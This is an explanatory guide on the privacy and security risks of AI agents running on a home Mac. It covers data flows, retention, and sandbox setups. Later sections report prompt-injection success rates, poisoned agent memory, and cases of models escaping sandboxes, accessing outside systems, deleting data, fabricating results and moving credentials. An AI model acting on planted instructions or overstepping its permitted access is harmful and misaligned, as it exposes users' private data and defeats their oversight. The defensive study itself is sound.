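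The result depends heavily on what Anthropic counts. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they used what was there without a reasonable justification in 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5's rate of unjustified use was 25.8%. The 3.1% and 39% figures are higher than these rates of unjustified use, so they may include uses Anthropic considered justified, or come from a different version of the test.

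Home users can't normally get Mythos, but Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, would probably behave much like Mythos 5.2 in this test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is also a good reason to avoid older models for work on a home computer.

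Anthropic measured the 3.1% in scenarios it chose to have a weak sandbox and something tempting outside it, and it ran the models without the safeguards in its products. Few spreadsheet tasks look like that, so the figure doesn't predict how often tasks will go wrong on the translator's Mac mini. The behaviour has also occurred outside artificial tests of this kind. In September, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it shouldn't have, an incident the company rated as low severity.

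A home computer is less protected than the test environment in one respect. With Remote Control's sandbox off, there may be no boundary to stop the agent from opening a settings file in another folder and using the token inside to finish a job. The test also measures what models do on their own initiative, which provides little evidence of how they respond to an attacker's instructions.

For a home user, the most useful finding may be that clear instructions reduced the models' attempts to reach outside the sandbox. These attempts fell by 68% to 96% when Anthropic told the models what the sandbox was, what they could access, and to stop and report if they lacked permission. The translator could do something similar by writing, "Use only the files in the Accounts folder, and ask me if you need anything else." This takes seconds, though a line in an ordinary message may have less effect than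 the standing instructions in the test.

Anthropic also combined those instructions with a way for the model to report holes in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action. Unjustified use of the holes then fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. The result is impressive, but the test's designers could tune the measures to the test, and 杨 reports that Anthropic itself cautions that such measures don't replace fixing the sandbox.

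### Three setups for the expenses spreadsheet

The translator could give the agent full access to the Mac mini, connect a single folder, or create a separate user account for it on the computer.

| Setup | What it exposes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Every file she can open, every site where she is signed in, and the keys and tokens in her home folder | Very little |
| One connected folder, no email connector | The spreadsheet and the tickets | Finding tickets elsewhere, using websites or desktop programs, sending the email |
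| Separate user account | A shared folder, plus whatever logins she adds to that account | Anything that needs her own mailbox, browser or private files |

With full access, she might run Claude Code from her home folder with the sandbox off, and let it use Chrome and the screen. If a ticket were missing from the folder, the agent could look in her downloads or get it from the rail company's website. Only this setup handles unexpected obstacles well, but it is also the only one in which a misread request or a malicious PDF could affect her clients' documents. The approval prompts would be her main protection.

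To limit the agent to a single folder, she would move the spreadsheet and tickets into a new folder called Accounts and connect only that. She would also have to leave her email connector off for this task, or the agent could still read and send mail, which would undo most of the benefit. The agent would update the spreadsheet and she would email the finished file herself, which adds perhaps a minute to the job. This setup also limits the harm from hidden instructions in a ticket, which could lead the agent to damage the spreadsheet but not to send it to anyone from her mailbox.

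A separate user account takes longer to set up but allows more kinds of work. She would create a standard account on the Mac mini, without administrator rights, and share the Accounts folder with it. In that account, she would sign in only to the rail company and a new email address for the agent. The operating system normally prevents one user from opening another's private files, and this applies to shell commands, MCP servers and computer use. The agent could therefore use a browser and desktop programs without reaching her client files.

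She could easily undermine this separation by signing in to her usual Claude account there. Connectors usually belong to the assistant account, so her own mailbox could become available again unless she disconnected it or used a second assistant account. She would also have to leave the agent's account signed in and the desktop app running. Her accountant would receive the email from an unfamiliar address, so she should warn the accountant beforehand.

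The single folder is the best choice for this one task, because she can easily do the work that this limit keeps the agent from doing. The separate account makes more sense if she wants the agent to collect receipts from websites every week or operate her invoicing program. Full access is hard to justify on a computer that holds other people's confidential documents, even though it is often the quickest to set up.

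## What data leaves the computer

The translator has put her spreadsheet and tickets in an Accounts folder on the Mac mini and connected only that folder. This limits what the agent can open, but data from those files still leaves the computer. To add the tickets to the spreadsheet, the agent has to send the tickets and at least part of the spreadsheet to the model, which runs on a company's servers.

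Claude Code runs on the Mac mini, where the files and tools stay, but it sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A prompt includes far more than the sentence the user typed, because each request for the model's next step contains the conversation so far, including the text of any file the agent has read. Some of the companies' assurances make this easy to miss. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that with Remote Control, Claude runs locally the whole time, "so nothing moves to the cloud", which is true only of the program.

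OpenAI made a similar promise about Codex that month, saying that files and credentials stay on the user's machine while screenshots, terminal output and diffs go to the phone. But a screenshot of an expenses spreadsheet would send the visible expenses to the phone, even if the file itself stayed on the computer.

Anthropic says that when a Cowork cloud session opens a local file, it processes the file on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also tells home users that Claude "fetches a copy of just that file". This suggests that the other files in the folder stay on the computer, but Anthropic still receives the whole file that was opened.

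### What one task sends

The translator's typed request reveals little more than that she has an accountant and took some trains. The tickets may show her full name, a booking reference, part of her card number and where she was on a particular day. The agent needs only the date and the fare, but it will probably send the model the whole page.

Command output can reveal things she never asked about. If the agent lists a folder to find the tickets, the model receives the names of all the other files there. TechFinitive's *How to remote control ChatGPT Codex from your phone* describes a test in which Codex looked through a computer's Downloads folder. When asked whether the folder contained any files of concern, Codex found an image of a driving licence and some bank statements. It may have recognised these by their names, but if it had to open them, their contents were also sent to OpenAI.

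Screenshots are harder to limit because they include whatever is on the screen, such as a message from a friend. When Anthropic extended computer use to Cowork in March, it warned users to pay attention to everything visible, according to heise's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code*. Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by computer use*, written for business customers, says that the company collects screenshots, the user's inputs and Claude's outputs, but nothing else from the computer's interface. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the user's ChatGPT data controls apply to screenshots as they do to typed messages.

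The phone then receives the reply and perhaps a notification. As of May, in Remote Control, Claude decided when to send a notification, usually when a long task finished or it needed a decision. The user could turn notifications on or off but couldn't choose which events triggered them. Notifications normally travel through Apple's or Google's notification service, and anyone near the phone may be able to read them on the lock screen. A question about a client's contract might reveal much more than "Expenses sent". The user can hide the text in the phone's settings.

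The table shows what happens to each kind of data on a personal account. The main retention rules come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*.

| Data | Where it goes | Who could read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | The company's servers and her phone | The company, anyone signed in to her account | Until she deletes the conversation, then up to 30 days |
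| File text and command output that the agent reads | The model on the company's servers | The company; also anyone signed in, if it appears in the conversation | Normally as long as the conversation |
| Whole files that a Cowork cloud session fetches | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | Until she deletes the session, subject to the same retention rules |
| Screenshots from computer use | The model; with Codex, also her phone | The company, anyone using her unlocked phone | In ChatGPT's Mac app, under the same rules as other uploads |
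| Notifications | Apple or Google, then her phone | Anyone who can see the lock screen | On the phone until she clears them |
| Claude Code's own transcript | The Mac mini's disk | Programs running under her user account | 30 days by default |

Claude Code also sends usage statistics to Anthropic, which says they contain no code or file paths, and error reports to Sentry, an outside service. Before the agent fetches a web page, Claude Code sends Anthropic the name of the site to check against a blocklist. Anthropic learns from this check which rail company she uses, but not which page the agent opened. She can turn off all three, though turning off the blocklist check removes a safeguard.

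### What the relay can read

If the data is encrypted only in transit, the relay's operator can read the translator's request, the agent's reply, her answers to approval prompts and any screenshots sent to her phone. End-to-end encryption would hide all of these from the operator.

Vaughan says OpenAI's Codex relay uses end-to-end encryption. He says the phone receives the computer's public key during pairing and uses it to set up an encrypted channel. The relay can read identifiers for the session and the devices, but not the prompts, file changes or approvals.

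There is little evidence that traffic between the phone and the computer is end-to-end encrypted. Vaughan (2026), in *Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141*, quotes an OpenAI release note that promises end-to-end encryption for "remote executors", the machines that carry out Codex's commands, but doesn't mention phones. OpenAI's May setup guide calls the relay only "secure". OpenAI also said that the relay keeps session context in sync wherever the user is signed in. That is possible with end-to-end encryption, but each new device would need a way to get the keys. Vaughan may still be right that the encryption covers phones, since the guide is older than the release note, but OpenAI should confirm it.

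A user's code can reach OpenAI's systems in readable form, even though the message from the phone is encrypted. The Mac mini decrypts the message, then sends it to the model over a separate connection, along with whatever the agent has read. Encrypting that connection can protect the data in transit, but OpenAI's systems need the readable text to run the model.

End-to-end encryption helps most when different companies run the relay and the model, because it stops the relay company from reading the user's data. When one company runs both, encryption mainly protects against an intruder who gets into the relay but not the systems that run the model.

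### Deletion and its exceptions

Both companies keep a conversation until the user deletes it, and then have up to 30 days to remove it from their systems. Anthropic's *Data usage* is confusing on this point because it gives Claude Code users who have turned training off a flat "30-day retention period". Neither that page nor the company's general retention page lists the newer Ultra plan, so both may be out of date. The translator is safer assuming that her conversations stay until she deletes them.

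Deleting a Cowork session also deletes the copies of files that Claude fetched for it. Anthropic says that after a session ends, it doesn't keep working files that Claude didn't return to the user, so a draft spreadsheet should disappear before the conversation about it does.

In Codex, the user has to archive a chat before deleting it. Archiving only hides the chat, and someone in a hurry could easily stop there. In the forum post *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a user complained that they could find no way to delete tasks in Codex's cloud version and no public rule on how long OpenAI kept them. The cloud problem doesn't affect the translator, whose tasks run on her own Mac, but it matters to programmers who switch between local and cloud tasks.

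Disconnecting an app doesn't delete what the agent has already read from it. If Codex searched a user's email for a missing ticket, the messages it used may remain in the chat after the user disconnects the mailbox. To remove them, the user has to delete the chat as well.

Both companies may keep some data after a user deletes it. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps deleted chats longer when it needs them for security, safety or legal reasons, and gives no time limit. These exceptions are unlikely to affect routine tasks such as buying train tickets, but they mean that neither company can promise a client that a document will be gone within 30 days.

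Feedback is much more likely to extend the retention period. If the user taps the thumbs-up button on Claude's reply, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. Claude Code's pop-up survey is less of a concern because the rating alone sends no part of the conversation. If she also agrees to let Anthropic look at the session, Claude Code uploads the full transcript and the raw log, after removing text that looks like a known type of key or token. It sends file contents unchanged, and Anthropic keeps them for up to six months.

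### Training settings

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on what people send to ChatGPT and Codex through personal accounts unless they opt out. Anthropic also trains on personal accounts' chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default.

The ordinary ChatGPT control covers conversations and Codex tasks, while a separate control in Codex's settings covers "full environments". Opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change the Codex control. OpenAI doesn't define "full environments" on that page, but the term suggests much more than the text of a chat, so the translator should check both controls.

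Anthropic's setting covers the entire related conversation and data from the Chrome extension. It excludes the raw content of connectors and MCP servers, though that content may be included if someone copies it into the conversation. An email that Claude reads through a connector therefore seems better protected than the same email read in Chrome.

If she allows training, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years in a form that it has separated from her identity.

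It is best to choose the training settings before the first task. Turning training off later keeps old conversations out of future training, but Anthropic can't remove them from a model it has already trained. Even with training off, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train the models that enforce its rules, and OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates one of the replies. Both companies also still receive and store the data.

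### Memory, local copies and other people

Since Cowork moved to the cloud, its tasks have shared a memory with the user's ordinary Claude chats. A client's name from one of the translator's invoicing tasks could therefore come up weeks later when she asks for a recipe. Local Cowork sessions don't use this memory. She can turn memory off for a single task from the menu beside the message box, which seems wise for anything that involves a client.

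ChatGPT has a memory feature for the Mac called Computer History, which records what a person does on the computer so ChatGPT can refer to it later. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that the feature uses the Mac's accessibility features to read on-screen text and track clicks, typing and switches between apps. IT Brief Australia reports that the Mac holds these records for up to 48 hours and OpenAI processes them on its servers to produce memories. OpenAI says it doesn't keep the records after processing unless the law requires it. The memories stay on the Mac as unencrypted text until the user deletes them.

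Memories stored on the Mac can still leave it. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, which describes an earlier feature based on screenshots, says that Codex may add relevant memories to a later session and may use them for training if the user's settings allow it. Computer History probably works similarly, because a cloud model has to receive a memory to use it.

Claude Code's transcripts on the Mac are also in plain text. The translator can shorten the 30-day retention period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting, but deleting a conversation on her phone may not remove the copy at home. For Cowork's local logs, Pluto Security recommends encrypting the whole disk. This protects the data if someone steals the Mac while it is switched off, but not if she runs a program that reads it or a relative uses the same login.

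Relatives' data can also leave the computer. If the translator's partner keeps tax documents in a folder she connects, or sends a message that is on screen when the agent takes a screenshot, the agent may pass these to the company under her account. Her partner can't see or delete the conversation or change the training setting, and may never know about it. Separate logins on the Mac would prevent most of this.

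Her clients are in the same position, and she has clearer duties to them. EU and UK data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities, but not a translator's paid work. A confidentiality clause may also forbid her to send a contract to an AI company. She should check these obligations before connecting a folder of client documents, because she can't take a document back once the model has received it.

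### Keeping the model at home

The only way to keep the file's contents from an AI company is to run the model on hardware the user controls. Some products do this for part of a task. In September, Perplexity introduced hybrid compute for its Personal Computer agent on Macs with Apple's own chips. *Perplexity Introduces 'Hybrid Compute' for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* (Voorhees, 2026) explains that a task starts in the cloud, while a small program on the Mac, called a classifier, looks for sensitive information. If it finds any, it asks the user whether that part of the work should go to a model on the Mac or to the cloud model. This also works for tasks sent from an iPhone, if the Mac is on and running Perplexity.

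For the translator, the local model could read the tickets and update the spreadsheet while a cloud model planned the task. How much privacy she gained would depend on the classifier, which might recognise a bank statement as sensitive but not a train ticket that shows where she was on Tuesday. Because the cloud model coordinates the work, it would still receive her request and might need some of the results.

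Perplexity showed Voorhees a demonstration in which a business owner started pricing research from her iPhone and her private price data never left her Mac. Voorhees had not yet tried the feature, so Perplexity is the only source for that claim so far. A week earlier, the company had released a stricter alternative called Portable Computer. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* reports that it keeps files and AI tasks on the user's own hardware and uses a cloud model only with permission. This is a better default for confidential work, because a classifier error can't send a document to the cloud without the user's approval.

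LM Studio lets people run the whole model at home. Its LM Link feature connects a phone or laptop to a model on another of the user's devices. LM Studio's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the company's server only helps the devices find each other, and that chats then travel through an end-to-end encrypted connection built on technology from the networking company Tailscale. Here the encryption does hide the conversation from the companies involved, because the connection ends at the user's own device, where the model runs.

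LM Link lets the phone use a model on the Mac mini but doesn't give access to the Mac's files, so it couldn't update the spreadsheet on its own. To do that from her phone, the translator would need an agent on the Mac, such as LM Studio's Bionic, and a way to control it remotely, such as the Agent Remote Control feature that LM Studio added in November. The company's statement about encryption is about LM Link and may not cover other features.

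She would also have to check which model Bionic was using. Each session can use a model on the same computer, on another of the user's devices, or in LM Studio's Secure Cloud. Leanpub's *Local Agents With LM Studio Bionic* suggests the cloud for tasks too large for home hardware. LM Studio (2026) promises Bionic users that it won't retain their data or train on it. That may be a better policy than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but data sent to the cloud still leaves the house.

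A user can test some of these claims. If the translator disconnects the Mac mini from the internet and the model still answers, the model must be running locally. The program could still send data once the computer is back online, but a network monitor would show that. She can't similarly check whether a company has deleted her data from its cloud.

The main drawback of running a model locally is the hardware it needs. Two of the three models that Perplexity offered for local work at launch have 35 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, each of these models takes up about 17.5 gigabytes of memory, more than many home computers have. The 9to5Mac reporter who covered LM Link has a 16-gigabyte MacBook Pro and uses LM Studio's search to avoid models that are too demanding for it. Smaller models fit, but they are more likely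 to misread a ticket or put a fare in the wrong column. The task could also take much longer on a slow machine.

For a list of train fares, a cloud model with training turned off is a reasonable choice. For clients' contracts, a local model is worth the expense if the translator will use it often. Otherwise, she would do better to leave those documents out. Either way, once the agent emails the spreadsheet, her email provider and her accountant's will each normally have a copy.

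### What an employer can see

The agency where the translator works may have the opposite problem, because it needs to know what agents do with its clients' documents. Many employers run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that this software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that local Cowork sessions use. Cloud sessions run outside the computer. The agency's software might record that the Claude app opened a contract and sent data to Anthropic, but not what the agent did with the contract in the cloud.

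Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* says the university held Cowork back mainly because Anthropic's central logs didn't include it, so staff couldn't investigate an incident or check for misuse. Anthropic has since closed much of that gap. Its Compliance API, which lets an organisation retrieve records of its members' activity, now covers Cowork on the desktop, web and phone. Administrators can also send activity data to their own monitoring systems. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), the separate audit log still didn't cover Cowork as of 14 September.

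Employees who read that Anthropic's standard retention period for business users of Claude Code is 30 days could easily miss that these records can last far longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that transcripts of local Cowork and Claude Code sessions available through the Compliance API are kept for six years unless the organisation sets its own limit. Cloud session transcripts have no default retention period. If the translator used an agency account to update her own expenses, the agency might be able to read the conversation years after she left.

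An employer that wants Anthropic to store as little as possible loses some of this oversight. Under zero data retention, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or replies after returning the answer, and the Compliance API doesn't capture local sessions. Zero data retention isn't available on personal plans and doesn't cover Cowork or Anthropic's newest models, including Fable 5.2. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for those models unless it makes an exception.

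The Compliance API covers only the organisation's accounts. If an employee uses a personal Claude account to start a cloud task with a client's file, the agency has no transcript from Anthropic. To prevent this, the agency would have to block personal accounts on its computers or keep client files off those computers.

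## Hostile content and the agent's own mistakes

The translator's request to update and send her expenses is genuine, comes from her own phone and account, and asks for nothing unusual. The account and device checks can establish that, but they don't cover what the agent does next. To do the job, the agent has to read tickets and emails that other people wrote, and some of that text may contain instructions meant for the agent. The agent may also misunderstand her.

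Anthropic warns Dispatch users about both problems. When a message from the phone starts a task on the desktop, a manipulated instruction or a phishing link "could cascade into actions that are difficult or impossible to undo". The company advises people to connect their phone and desktop only if they are comfortable with everything the agent could do, including things they would never ask for.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

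A prompt injection can leak someone's data only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. For example, an agent that can't send data out can't leak it, even if a web page has misled it.

The spreadsheet task combines private data, content from outside, and a way to send data out. The spreadsheet shows what the translator spends and where she travels. The tickets are PDFs from outside, and one of them might come from someone posing as the rail company. The last step is sending an email with an attachment. In the single-folder setup, the translator sends that email herself, so the agent has no way to send data out.

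The danger goes beyond leaks, and Anthropic describes it as one that affects any agent that can read private data and act for the user. An attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and mislead any vulnerable agent that reads it, so being unknown doesn't protect the translator. According to ITPro, OpenAI has warned that because agents can do much of what their users can, the impact of a successful attack could be "just as broad".

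### How often attacks succeed

AI companies publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has some of the most detailed recent figures. Anthropic tested the model with and without its special defences against prompt injection. The first is a filter that checks what a tool returns, such as a web page, and flags text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a second check to this filter, which blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

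| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without these defences | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 2,800 across 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% (filter) |
| Browser, in Cowork | 1,100 across 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Coding, against the stronger of two attackers | 8,000 across 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% (filter) |

The browser test is the closest to what the translator does. Without the defences, 29 attacks succeeded, all in scenarios Anthropic considers low-severity. Cowork always runs the filter, so its users never run the model without any defences. If they leave auto mode off, their risk is probably between the two figures.

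The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Attempts within one scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to treat the test as 110 trials. If attacks could succeed in 2.7% of scenarios like these, a test of this size would still record no successes about one time in 20. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and attacks prepared for the current model might succeed more often.

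The coding figures come from tests with an unusually well-prepared attacker. The security company Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. A stranger who emails the translator a fake ticket doesn't know her setup and may get only one try. Over 200 attempts, though, the trained attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, even with the filter on.

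Many of these failures came from older models. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a request that may involve hacking or dangerous biology, they pass it to an earlier Claude model. In the coding test, every successful attack occurred when this fallback model responded, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, fallback models accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. A person who selects the newest model may therefore get an older one during an attack, perhaps because the malicious text triggers the classifier. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

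Anthropic has since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Opus 5 was already close to Fable 5.1, with attack success rates of 0.18% in computer use and 2.09% in the browser without the special defences.

A good result on one test may not carry over to another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's newer set of 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded against the same model in seven when the defences were off. The defences may have differed between the two tests, but new attacks can also find weaknesses that earlier ones missed.

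*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI gave on 7 October. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks but 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside material such as an email. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 got through. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described a similar gap in the previous generation. The indirect figure matters more for a home computer, because the translator has no reason to attack her own agent.

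OpenAI and Anthropic use different attacks, so their rates aren't comparable. Gray Swan runs the same benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, on several companies' models. It measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. In results Anthropic published in September, the chance was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's highest rate was 4.1%, in computer use.

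Anthropic has an obvious interest in publishing a table that it leads, but Gray Swan ran the tests and built the benchmark with British and American government institutes, which makes this better evidence than a company's private test. OpenAI has improved its models since then and describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if gaps anywhere near this size remain, the choice of model probably affects the translator's risk more than most of the settings she could change.

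### How small rates add up

If each malicious item the agent reads has an independent 1% chance of misleading it, the chance that it resists 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. In general, for a success rate *p* and *n* independent exposures, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 exposures, that chance would be about 7% at the 0.07% rate Anthropic measured for computer use, and 93% at the browser rate of 2.64%.

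Only hostile items count as exposures in this calculation, and most of what an agent reads is harmless. The translator's agent might take years to receive 100 malicious tickets or emails. An agent that searches unfamiliar websites every day could reach 100 exposures much sooner.

Real exposures are also not independent. Each attack faces the same model and filter, and attackers reuse their tricks, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If each of the 1,100 attempts in Anthropic's browser test had had an independent 2.64% chance of success, attempts would have succeeded in about 26 of the 110 scenarios. They succeeded in only 10, because scenarios with one success tended to have others.

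VentureBeat reported a more extreme case from February. In a test of Opus 4.6 using a computer's screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 98% by the 20th, so in some situations the model was resisting every time.

If the average rate stays the same, this kind of clustering means the 63% estimate is too high. However, attackers can learn from failed attempts, which raises the rate over time. A trick that works once is also likely to work again, on the same person and on everyone else with the same agent. The calculation is therefore a good reason to take a 1% rate seriously, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen to any one user.

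### Poisoned memory

A prompt injection normally affects only the task in progress. But if the agent saves the planted text in its memory between tasks, the text can keep influencing the agent long after the user has deleted the email it came from.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested the effects of such tampering on a live OpenClaw installation. It ran on a Mac mini and was connected to Gmail, local files and, in test mode, the payment service Stripe. The researchers altered three kinds of saved material: the agent's memory, which contains facts and habits it has learned; its identity files, which describe the agent, its owner and the rules it should follow; and its skills, which are add-ons that contain instructions and sometimes program code.

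The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as sending a passport scan to a stranger, refunding customers without review or permanently deleting recent emails. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| What the researchers altered | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
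|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

With nothing altered, the agents took a drastic, harmful step without checking with their owners 24.6% of the time on average, which is already worrying. Tampering raised the rate to between 64% and 74%, depending on the kind of material.

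Skills containing harmful program code were the hardest attacks to resist. Harmful written instructions in a skill misled Opus 4.6 only 3.3% of the time, but harmful code succeeded every time because the agent ran it without reading it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the code first and refused to run it, so the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time. A better model may therefore be little help against a malicious skill, and the translator should be as careful about installing any skill as she would be about a program from a stranger.

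These rates are for an attacker who already has a way in. The researchers planted false memories and identity changes by messaging the agent, and they installed the skills themselves. The models they used are now well behind the newest ones.

Several defences were then tested on Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst. Adding safety facts to its memory, such as a note that refunds are irreversible, reduced the attacks' average success rate after tampering from about 88% to 50%. Adding safety rules to its identity files reduced it to 60%. A checklist that the agent had to complete before acting worked better, lowering the rate to 17.5% for altered memory and 9.2% for altered identity files. The rate for skills fell only to 63.8%, because harmful code could run without the model evaluating it. Installing the checklist did little unless it also loaded at the start of each session.

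Another defence was an instruction to the agents to be wary of changing their memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. Across the four models, it cut the share of malicious changes that got through from 87% to 5%, but it also cut the share of harmless updates, such as a new contact's details, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents can't tell the two apart, and that protecting the files effectively stops the agent from learning. That may be too pessimistic for everyday use, where an owner could approve a harmless update when the agent asked, though the owner would have to answer many more questions.

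The OpenClaw study does not establish how an outsider would alter the memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested an attacker who could only send an email or a calendar invitation. They paired each of five memory systems with four models: a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the lighter versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4. They gave each agent a simulated working week of emails and meetings, then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each.

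The agents saved the malicious content about 98% of the time. Two of the five systems rewrite material before saving it, which sometimes removed the harmful part. When the user later made an ordinary request, the planted memory influenced the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. The agent could, for example, leak information or send email to the wrong person.

Torres and colleagues also built a defence that decides what the agent may save, then screens memories again before the agent uses them. It weighs information by its source, so a statement from the user counts for more than one from an unknown sender. They report that it "dramatically" reduced the attack's success with little loss of usefulness. But AI models make many of these judgements, and hostile text might mislead them too. The strictest version has a second model look for signs that someone has tricked the first.

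The 60% figure doesn't predict how often Claude or ChatGPT would fail, because it comes from tests with simulated email tools, experimental memory systems and fairly small models. The high saving rate is more relevant, because it shows what happens when an agent saves nearly everything it reads without checking who wrote it. The translator could send her accounts to the wrong address in December because of an email from June, and she would be unlikely to connect the two. According to Anthropic, Dispatch users can view, edit and delete what Claude remembers. She should check it occasionally, especially for contact details and standing instructions she doesn't recognise.

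### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can do serious damage without any hostile text. Geambasu and colleagues cite one agent that deleted a whole inbox when asked to remove a single confidential message, and another that erased a codebase while trying to fix a permissions problem. In both cases, the request was reasonable and the agent had the access it needed, but it chose a far more destructive method than the user wanted. They also describe less dramatic mistakes, such as mixing up dates in a long email thread.

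Memory can cause mistakes even when everything in it is true. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent recalls a fact that resembles the current task but should not affect it. For example, a note that the user is impatient might lead the agent to choose less careful settings for an important operation. Failures of this kind rose from 5.1% without memory to more than 50% with it. If the translator once told Claude that she hates long checks, it could later skip one she would have wanted for her accounts.

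Other incidents involve agents that crossed a boundary to finish a task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had searched its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

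In October, Anthropic followed this with *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which also covered the company's own use of its models. That use is closer to a home user's situation than a security test is.

The translator has little reason to fear that her agent will attack another organisation, because she is giving it a spreadsheet task, not telling it to break into something as a tester would in a security test. She has more reason to worry about what it does when it gets stuck. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5, including deleting infrastructure, making up results and moving credentials. OpenAI attributed the increase to the model's greater persistence.

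Persistence is also what people want from an agent they have left alone with a job. If one of the translator's tickets is missing, a persistent agent might save her some trouble by finding it in her email. It might also open folders she had forgotten about, or estimate the fare and enter it as if it came from a ticket. An invented fare could be harder to notice than a deleted file, because the spreadsheet would look complete.

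Newer models seem much better in this respect. Informed by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) similarly claims that the model is much less likely than recent ones to ignore its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse. Both companies were describing products they had just launched, and one test, even with a score of 0%, can't cover every way a model might get stuck. But together with the sharp fall in unjustified behaviour in Anthropic's sandbox tests, these results are a strong reason to use a current model.

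A mistake can also be harder to repair at home than at work. A software company normally keeps earlier versions of its code, so it can recover if an agent erases the latest one. The translator may have only one copy of her accounts. A backup that the agent can't reach would let her restore them after a bad edit or deletion, even one caused by hostile text, but it wouldn't help her take back an email the agent had already sent.

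### What each defence achieves

Training has probably done the most to reduce prompt injection in computer use. On the same test without the special filter, attacks succeeded 2.50% of the time against Fable 5 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1. Part of the difference may come from other changes, since both models sometimes passed requests to a fallback. The main objection to relying on training is that it makes successful attacks less likely but doesn't rule them out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Training also gives no protection when an older model answers or when harmful code runs without a model reading it.

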